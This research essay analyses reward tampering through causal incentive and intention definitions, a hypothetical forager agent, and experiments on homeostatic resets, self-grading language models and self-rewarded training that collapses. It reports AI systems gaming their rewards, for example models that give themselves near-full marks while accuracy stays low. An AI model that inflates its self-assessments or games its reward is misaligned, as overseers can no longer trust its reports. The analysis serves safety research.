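The forager that came together by chance has only ever wanted a high reading, so its target is the reading itself. Every path to the reward therefore passes through the target, and none counts as tampering. Drinking a sweetened drink counts as tampering if the target is energy, but not if the target is the pleasant taste that the drinker wants. Two observers who disagree about such a case can see that they disagree about the target and not about the causal facts.

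The definition doesn't cover an agent that switches off its own learning, because its reward remains accurate. One could extend the definition to cover changes to anything that reward influences, but then a person who resolved to ignore a pleasure might count as tampering with it.

The definition works poorly when the reward is part of what matters. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that makes her feel content whatever happens around her. If the target is how well her life is going, which includes her contentment, then nobody can change the target and the reward separately, and the second condition has no clear meaning. The observer could restrict the target to other things, such as her health and friendships, but then the drug counts as tampering, just as the electrode does for a rat. If the target is contentment alone, the drug is acceptable, but so is the electrode, even for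 a rat that forgets to eat. Many people would allow the drug and object to the electrode, but none of these targets gives both verdicts.

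## How can deliberate tampering be told from a side effect?

This definition of tampering depends on how an action affects the reward, regardless of why the agent takes it. Suppose the forager's reset is now a pressure plate across the route to the left-hand food site. A forager that goes left steps on the plate, which sets its gauge to 1 whether or not it finds food. Going right avoids the plate. The chance of food is still 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right.

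Both agents go left, the energy-maximiser because the food is more likely to be there and the gauge-maximiser because the plate guarantees it a reading of 1. If the target is energy and the baseline is going right, both have tampered in the same way, but only the gauge-maximiser did it for the sake of the reading.

Someone who says that an agent tampers with its reward could be making any of three claims:

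- the agent's action changes its reward improperly;
- a policy that is best for the agent's goal would make that change, because the change pays;
- this agent takes the action because of that change.

Only the first is true of the energy-maximiser. The first two are true of a forager whose reward is the gauge reading but which goes left out of habit. A forager that heads for a broken plate, hoping for a full gauge, is trying to tamper even though doing so changes nothing.

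### Incentives describe optimal policies

The instrumental control incentive bears on the second claim. As Everitt and colleagues define it in *Agent Incentives*, an agent has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π\* and some alternative decision d,

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa^D].

Here pa^D is what the agent observes when it decides, and U_{X_d} is the utility when X alone takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen d. The graphical criterion is the path rule.

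To apply this to the plate, let P be 1 if the forager steps on it and 0 otherwise. The arrows are D → P → G and D → E → G. The gauge-maximiser's best policy is to go left, which gives an expected reading of 1. If P took the value it would have had after going right, the gauge would copy energy and the expected reading would fall to 0.8. The gauge-maximiser therefore has an incentive to influence the plate. The energy-maximiser steps on the plate every time but has no incentive to influence it, because no directed path leads from P to E.

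This comparison uses only a model and its optimal policies. To conclude that a particular forager goes left for the sake of the plate, we would also have to know that it wants a high reading and chooses its route to get one. The incentive also doesn't show that the influence is improper, since an agent whose reward counts diamonds has an incentive to move diamonds even when moving them is its intended task.

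An agent can also tamper on purpose when the formal incentive is absent. Suppose a third route has no plate and always leads to food. This route also gives a reading of 1, so one optimal policy doesn't use the plate, and the condition no longer holds for every optimal policy. A forager might still take the left-hand route because it knows the plate will fill its gauge.

### When the rule for the reward is learned

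The path rule can miss systematic influence. Kenton and colleagues found this with the recommender system whose utility is the number of clicks a model predicts. No path leads from the user's influenced opinions to that utility, but training the model on past clicks can reintroduce the influence.

The following numbers are invented. A new user clicks on 60% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones. Calm posts don't change users, but a user who sees angry posts for a month becomes angrier and then clicks on 90% of them.

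| Data used to train the click model | Prediction for calm posts | Prediction for angry posts | System recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts shown to new users | 0.6 | 0.4 | Calm posts |
| Past clicks from month-long feeds | 0.6 | 0.9 | Angry posts |
| Past clicks from month-long feeds, if angry posts didn't change people | 0.6 | 0.4 | Calm posts |

The same diagram fits all three rows. In the second row, changing one user's opinions wouldn't change the prediction for that user, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. But the last two rows differ only in how angry posts affect people, and that difference changes the recommendation. If H stands for the influenced opinions, this dependence is M_H → M_U → M_D, a path between mechanism variables, which the ordinary diagram leaves out.

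Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually, as in the first row. But the diagram doesn't show which model the engineers trained, so Kenton and colleagues trust the path rule only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on other mechanisms. They say their example casts doubt on several applications of the rule, including the reward-tampering paper and path-specific objectives. The results in those papers still follow where the condition holds, but someone has to check that it does.

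Many physical mechanisms meet the condition. For example, the relation between altitude and air temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Kenton and colleagues expect the condition to fail in data from human societies and from reinforcement learning agents during training, because agents change their rules in response to other rules.

A learned internal reward also breaks the condition, although this is an inference from their example. Suppose the forager's gauge learns from experience how much relief to register for each food. Berries always relieve 0.6 of the forager's hunger. Syrup relieves 0.4 at first, but 0.9 once regular eating has made the body depend on it. A gauge trained on regular meals of syrup gives it 0.9, so the forager chooses syrup. If syrup didn't cause dependence, the gauge would have learned to give it 0.4, and the forager would choose berries.

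The forager's choice therefore responds to the way syrup changes its body, even if today's gauge reading depends only on the food's taste and no arrow runs from dependence to the gauge. An engineer who checked only the arrows would conclude that the forager had no reason to make itself dependent.

A modeller can show the missing path by adding the earlier meals as ordinary variables. Past choices then cause dependence, dependence affects relief, and relief trains the gauge. Since the theorem in *Agent Incentives* covers a single decision, the modeller would have to treat the forager's whole policy as that decision. This approach is feasible for a robot with a log of its meals, but for an animal the modeller would have to reconstruct much of what its reward system has learned from.

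### Changing what the action does to the reward

Kenton and colleagues use adaptation to identify agents, and suggest it can also test whether an agent does something on purpose. To test whether tampering is deliberate, the experimenter changes how the action affects the reward, makes sure the agent knows about the change, and checks whether its policy changes.

When the reset is a button, a simple test for deliberate tampering is to disconnect it. A forager that pressed the button to get a high reading will then go to look for food, while one that pressed it out of habit or because it likes the click will keep pressing.

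The plate is a harder case because it lies on the way to the food. In this table, we assume the forager knows about every change. The numbers are the expected energy or gauge reading after going left and after going right.

| What the experimenter does | Energy-maximiser | Gauge-maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | Left (0.8 or 0.2) | Left (1 or 0.2) |
| Disconnects the plate | Left (0.8 or 0.2) | Left (0.8 or 0.2) |
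| Moves the plate to the right-hand route | Left (0.8 or 0.2) | Right (0.8 or 1) |
| Makes the gauge read 1 on either route | Left (0.8 or 0.2) | No preference (1 or 1) |

Disconnecting the plate doesn't distinguish the two foragers. The gauge-maximiser loses its original reason, but the food now gives it another reason to go left. Moving the plate does distinguish them, because the gauge-maximiser follows it. So an agent's tampering may have been deliberate even if its policy doesn't change after one experiment.

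A change of policy can also mislead. If the plate also opens a gate in front of the food, removing the plate will make the energy-maximiser go elsewhere. The experimenter should therefore cut only the connection between the plate and the gauge. In a brain, where one signal may affect reward, alertness and movement, it may be impossible to cut one connection without disturbing the others.

### What the agent intended

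*The Reasons that Agents Act* tests for purpose by guaranteeing an outcome instead of removing it. As a first approximation, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

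The last row of the table applies this test to the foragers. If both routes guaranteed a reading of 1, the gauge-maximiser would do just as well going right as going left, so it intended the high reading. The energy-maximiser would still lose 0.6 by going right, so the high reading was a side effect for it.

The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′. It looks for a set of variables Y, and a set of random circumstances W, such that

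E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_π|W}].

On the right-hand side, the agent follows π′, but in the circumstances W the variables Y take the values they would have had under π. Neither W nor Y may contain anything unnecessary. W is needed because an agent can be responsible for an outcome on some occasions and merely lucky on others. For example, after going right, the forager finds food in two of the ten equally likely draws. In those two, the gauge would have read 1 on either route, so the gauge-maximiser intentionally caused the reading only in the other eight.

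Y can contain several variables because an agent may need more than one reason to act. Alice, for instance, gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone.

Whether an agent intends an effect can depend on which alternative its choice is compared with. Suppose the forager goes left although a third route always leads to food. The plate gives it no advantage over the third route, so by that comparison the forager does not intend the plate's effect. But the plate is the only reason going left is better than going right. The paper therefore defines intention relative to a set of policies the agent could have followed.

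Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In another of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but not intentionally. Likewise, a forager that doesn't know about the plate can't intend the plate's effect on its gauge.

Not every side effect is an accident. The paper's definition covers direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, but the broader notion of indirect intent includes side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. By that standard, Bob intended to destroy the car, and an energy-maximiser that knows the plate will ruin its gauge intends to ruin it. Designers have reason to worry about such a forager even though it gains nothing from tampering.

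*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an intention quotient, a score that places an agent on a scale relative to other possible behavior. Suppose the scale runs from the lowest to the highest probability of the outcome that any policy could achieve. Both foragers are certain to step on the plate, so both would get the top score for a full gauge. Such a score measures how effectively an agent brings about an outcome, and would have to be combined with a test of what the agent would otherwise have done.

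### Where the two accounts disagree

The path rule also holds for intended outcomes, so the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* should give the same result as the instrumental control incentive for the recommender trained on month-long feeds. If a particular user were guaranteed to become angrier, calm posts would score no better for that user, so the system doesn't intend to make the user angrier. Yet Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret the system as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because its policy adapts to how posts change them.

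The disagreement seems to be about which system has the purpose. When the recommender chooses a post, making the user angrier does not serve its objective. But the recommender and the process that trains its click model, taken together, do benefit from angrier users, because angry users supplied the clicks behind the high predictions. Similarly, when the forager chooses syrup, it seeks only a high reading, but the learning that shaped its gauge has favoured dependence. Whether or not we call that deliberate, changing the forager's current goal won't fix it as long as the gauge keeps learning from the same meals.

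### Policies that no longer learn

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when that outcome is guaranteed. The two definitions agree if the agent is optimal after every intervention and prefers its policy to an alternative only when its policy gains strictly more utility. The gauge-maximiser could violate the second condition. If its gauge were guaranteed to read 1 on either route, it might keep going left for no particular reason, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it hadn't intended the high reading.

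Frozen policies cause a bigger problem. A frozen forager that can't perceive changes to the plate will go left in every row of the table, and its behaviour won't show why. If retrained copies follow the plate when it moves, the reading explains why training produced the behaviour, but the frozen forager may only have a habit of turning left.

Testing a frozen policy that can observe the change is more informative. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to collect a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin could not fully explain why it ran right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped going to the end when the coin was put in front of it, which is evidence that it had intended to get the coin.

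*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends a looser standard, based on a legal definition by R. A. Duff that doesn't explicitly require planning. To act with the intention of causing an outcome, an agent must want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Training makes an action more likely if it has led to reward, and the paper suggests that this might count as acting on a belief, with the caveat that this may stretch the word. The frozen forager could then intend to fill its gauge even while it keeps stepping on a dead plate. That standard seems too generous, since it makes habit hard to distinguish from purpose.

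*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead treats an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was designed the way it was in order to cause that outcome. This definition works for a robot whose engineers wanted it to reset its gauge, but not for an animal, which nobody designed. It can also fail for a trained robot if its engineers didn't foresee what it would learn.

Animals are also rarely optimal, so a test that requires the best response to every change will miss some of their purposes. The framework of Jørgensen and colleagues allows other standards through a rationality relation, which lists the policies that would count as rational in each situation. An observer could, for example, accept any policy within 0.1 of the best. However, more goals will fit the same behaviour under a looser standard.

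### Telling the agent about the change

An experimenter can describe the change to a language model in words. *The Reasons that Agents Act* reports several such tests on GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The paper takes this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same definition to build benchmarks that check whether models have consistent intentions.

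Another test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper suggests instead that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

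The same thing could happen when an experimenter tells an agent that its reset no longer works. A sophisticated forager might stop pressing the button because it infers from the message that somebody is watching. As a control, the experimenter could tell it about an irrelevant change, such as a new coat of paint on the button. If the forager also stops pressing after that message, being sent a message explains its behaviour better than losing the reset does.

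## What have experiments with internal rewards shown?

The forager and the results of every test on it are imaginary, but researchers have trained real agents on rewards computed from the agents' own needs, grades or confidence. They observed what happened when an agent could raise such a reward without doing its task.

### A reward for satisfied needs

Hunger makes an animal look for food, and eating relieves the hunger. In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin built a theory of reward on this pattern. Their homeostatic reward is the reduction in an agent's drive, a single number that sums up its unmet needs. They proved that an agent that seeks this reward also seeks physiological stability. Other researchers have since proposed homeostatic rewards as a safer target for artificial agents, because an agent whose needs are satisfied has little reason to do anything extreme.

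Metoyer, in a single-author preprint, tested whether such a reward is safe from tampering. The agent is the one that can set its own needs to zero. Each of its three needs, h, changes at every step according to

h_{t+1} = h_t + g − relief.

The growth rate g is small, such as 1/160. Seeing a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door relieves the corresponding need completely. The reward for relief is the drop in drive D, which is the sum of the squared needs.

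The agent also has a task. In DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward of up to 1, and slightly less the longer the agent takes.

The rewards for relief can never add up to more than 0.75 in one episode. Each of them is the drive before a step minus the drive after it, so all the values in between cancel:

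(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T.

The drive starts at 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so the agent can gain at most 0.75 in total reward from reducing it. Pressing the reset repeatedly gains nothing in the long run. If each of the three needs grows to 0.1 after a reset, the agent loses 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 in reward, and the next reset only restores that 0.03. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, as they did in training.

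An agent that never completes its task can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. To see what it could earn by completing the task, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task, then added either one reset at the start or that reset and a second just before the goal. The better of these two plans earned at least 1.462 in every layout. In a simplified DoorKey, small enough to solve exactly, the best policy also pressed the reset once or twice and then reached the goal. The reset added only 0.012 there when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster.

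Anyone who studied only the optimal policies would therefore expect an agent to press the reset once or twice and then do its job.

### What the agents learned instead

Metoyer trained the agents with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and repeated each experiment from 20 random starting points. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

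| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents with the reset also did worse than agents that received no reward for relief, which solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation on.

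These agents behaved almost at random rather than pressing the reset over and over. They picked up the key in 73–92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. An agent choosing randomly among its seven actions would press the reset on 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it less often than that, on 6% or 10% of steps depending on normalisation. When needs grew faster, they pressed it on 27% or 19%. This was enough to keep their needs low and collect 93–96% of the available reward for relief. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to conclude that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

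The agents that failed had never mastered the task. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at some point, typically after about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned how to get there. Metoyer's untested explanation is that random presses already bring frequent relief, which drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

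Charging for the reset solved the problem. The next table shows the results for DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the simplified DoorKey, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for pressing it exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy would still press once and go on to the goal, but 17 of the 20 trained agents failed. At 0.1, every agent solved the task, although 7 still averaged at least one press per episode. The success at 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of the 20 would solve the task.

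The causal definitions classify the reset itself as tampering through an internal state, and the agent has an incentive to use the reset because the best plans use it. But the size of this incentive, 0.012, does not indicate that having the reset available will stop the agent from learning its task. The instrumental control incentive compares the results of optimal policies, and these agents were far from optimal. A designer could therefore calculate correctly that tampering gains the agent very little and still end up with an agent that tampers and does nothing useful.

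It is also unclear whether the agents pressed the reset on purpose. They pressed it less when the penalty for pressing was higher, which is the pattern used to test for purpose. But Metoyer trained new agents at each penalty level, so the result shows that the payoff shaped their training and doesn't establish what any trained agent was trying to achieve by pressing the reset.

The evidence comes from two small simulated worlds and one learning algorithm. Metoyer calculated the returns on the 200 layouts only after the experiments, and for an agent that sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. A different learner, or the same one with different settings, might have found the goal. But Metoyer registered the predictions before the main experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, so there is less reason to suspect that only the striking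 results were reported.

### Models that grade their own work

With a homeostatic reward, an agent whose needs are already at zero earns nothing by resetting them again. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) consider a reward that an agent can collect at every step.

Suppose the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can always take a manipulating action that yields 1. Actions that affect the reward only by changing the state of the task yield at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. Let γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. An agent that manipulates the reward forever then earns

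1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no policy can do better. An agent that spends one step on the task and then behaves optimally earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task. If honest work yields at most 0.8, for example, each step of it costs the agent at least 0.2, so an optimal agent never does any.

Africa and Ting tested this on two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. One set of models received an external score as their reward. A second set also graded their own answers, but the grade had no effect on the reward. For a third set, the grade was the reward. The second and third sets received the same instructions, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

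The clearest results are for Llama's summaries. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the grade rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when grades set the reward. When grades didn't set the reward, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

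Separating the grade from the reward thus removed about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. Some of that reduction may come from higher accuracy rather than lower grades, since accuracy can rise when the reward depends on it. The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret. Africa and Ting see it as overconfidence, but they scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words would get a low score, and a model that graded it highly wouldn't be overconfident.

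Mistral inflated its grades too, yet it still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. It seems simpler and more likely that Mistral could already add and that training didn't discourage correct answers, because a correct sum doesn't change the reward when the grade alone sets it. The proof implies that the model should always give itself full marks, but it doesn't cover what the model should write before the grade.

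The experimenters changed the rule that connects the grade to the reward, a rare example of the kind of intervention that Kenton and colleagues recommend. The models' behaviour changed in response, so the grade affected training when it set the reward. If the grade is meant to measure the quality of the answer, giving a bad summary full marks is tampering with the output of the reward system. Otherwise, one could say that the model chose a high reward when the experimenters let it choose.

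The study is small, covering two models and three tasks, with 500 rounds in each training run. Africa and Ting don't report how many times they repeated each run. They also warn that separating grades from rewards might not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiment didn't test this.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also learn through majority voting, without explicitly grading its own answers. It answers the same problem many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The idea is that answers a model gives consistently are more likely to be right.

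Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with 32 answers per problem. At best, training roughly doubled the model's performance on competition problems it hadn't trained on. But when it trained on a large set of difficult problems, its performance peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward jumped. The model had started writing essentially random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem.

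In this case, thinking about optimal policies does give some warning. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, a model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, so it gets the highest possible reward. But so does a model that always gives the correct answer, or any other answer it can repeat reliably. Since these policies all get the same reward, which one the model ends up with depends on what is easiest to learn. This differs from Metoyer's experiments, where the optimal policies did the task but the learner didn't.

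Why a model gets stuck on its early answers can be worked out from a formula in He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward at each step, with a penalty for changing too much at once, the probability would become

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on the size of the penalty. With k = 3, a probability of 0.4 rises to 0.67, then to 0.86 and then to 0.95. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but it moves in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct. As long as the same answer stays in the majority, the model becomes more and more certain of it.

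### Confidence as a reward

Confidence rewards work in a similar way, but they are higher when the model assigns high probabilities to its own words. He and colleagues trained a small model with such a reward on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. The effects on other problems were less predictable. When they trained the model on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

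They also compared majority voting with four confidence rewards in longer training. Performance rose and then fell under nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The failures depended on the formula:

- Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an answer favours short answers. If every word has a probability of 0.9, for example, two words score 0.81 and ten words score only 0.35.
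- Averaging confidence over the words removes that advantage, but the model learned to raise its average by repeating itself.
- Majority voting and a reward called self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess, led to slower declines.

Early gains can also be misleading. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and tested it on about 500 mathematics problems. During the first 20 steps, correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had mainly learned to use the required format. By step 40, the total in any format had dropped to 261 according to the entries in the paper's table, although the text gives 235.

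How soon a model collapses seems to depend heavily on its prior training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting improved only models specialised in mathematics. A general model trained on science problems improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, though in He and colleagues' experiments it was one of the slower rewards to fail.

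A model may still learn something from its own votes. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how a training step changes a model's parameters under majority voting and under training on the correct answers. On five models, the two methods' expected changes pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. Each step combines many problems, and wrong votes on different problems mostly push the model in unrelated directions. If a step covers 100 times as many problems, the useful signal grows about 100 times, while the unrelated errors grow only about 10 times.

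Reward errors that push in the same direction don't cancel out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of learning unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. Training on the correct answers still produced the better model in the end. These results may also help explain the later collapses, although this is an inference. A model that has begun to give one answer to every problem makes the same mistake everywhere, so its errors reinforce one another.

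### Did these models tamper?

Under majority voting, the most common answer serves as the answer key. Each answer is one vote among 32, so it can rarely change the key and earns its reward by matching it. A causal graph of one answer would therefore show almost no opportunity to tamper. But training changes how the model answers in general, which also changes the key. The model's policy therefore influences the rule that rewards it, much as the recommender's click model depended on how earlier posts had changed its users.

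Under the definition built from a target and a baseline, the collapse is tampering if the reward is supposed to track correctness and the baseline is the model before its collapse. The reward has risen along a path that bypasses correctness, and it no longer indicates which answers are right. It is less clear whether the collapse is tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the formula for the reward never changed and the researchers deliberately let the model supply the answer key. Shafayat and colleagues call the result reward hacking, which fits the view that the model exploited a bad measure without altering it.

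Confidence rewards are harder still to classify. The same probabilities determine both what the model writes and its reward, so the model has no separate reward function to tamper with. Any training that changes the policy also changes how the model would score a given answer. The policy partly constitutes the reward, as the components of total cholesterol make up the total. Researchers can still observe that confidence has stopped tracking correctness, but the causal definitions require an arrow from the policy to a distinct reward, which is missing here.

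### What did the rats' electrodes change?

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats repeated an action that delivered electric current to parts of their brains, including the septal area, deep in the forebrain. "Positive reinforcement" describes this repeated behaviour.

Repeated pressing alone can't show that the site is a pleasure centre, as it is commonly called. The animal may enjoy the result, or it may be driven to seek something that gives it little pleasure.

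It also leaves open which variable the current changed. The current might have set the rat's reward signal directly, or imitated a signal that normally indicates food or relief. It might instead have acted on the learning process, strengthening whatever the rat had just done without making it any more rewarding. The rat would keep pressing in all three cases, but they correspond to different causal routes. Calling the stimulation tampering by the standard of evolved function requires only that such signals evolved to track food and other things the animal needs. Everitt and colleagues class it more specifically as tampering with the reward function, which assumes an answer about where the current acted.

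This problem doesn't arise in the artificial experiments, because the researchers wrote the reward themselves. Metoyer knew that the reward was the drop in drive, Africa and Ting knew when it was the grade, and the researchers who trained models on votes or confidence knew the formula. They didn't have to find the reward before showing that it no longer matched the agent's task.

None of these experiments tests whether an observer could start with an unlabelled system, locate its internal reward and show that the system tampers with it. Researchers could test this by training agents on a secret reward and asking a second team to identify it through interventions. Metoyer's agents would be a hard first case because Kenton and colleagues' procedure assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, and an agent with a working reset behaved almost at random.
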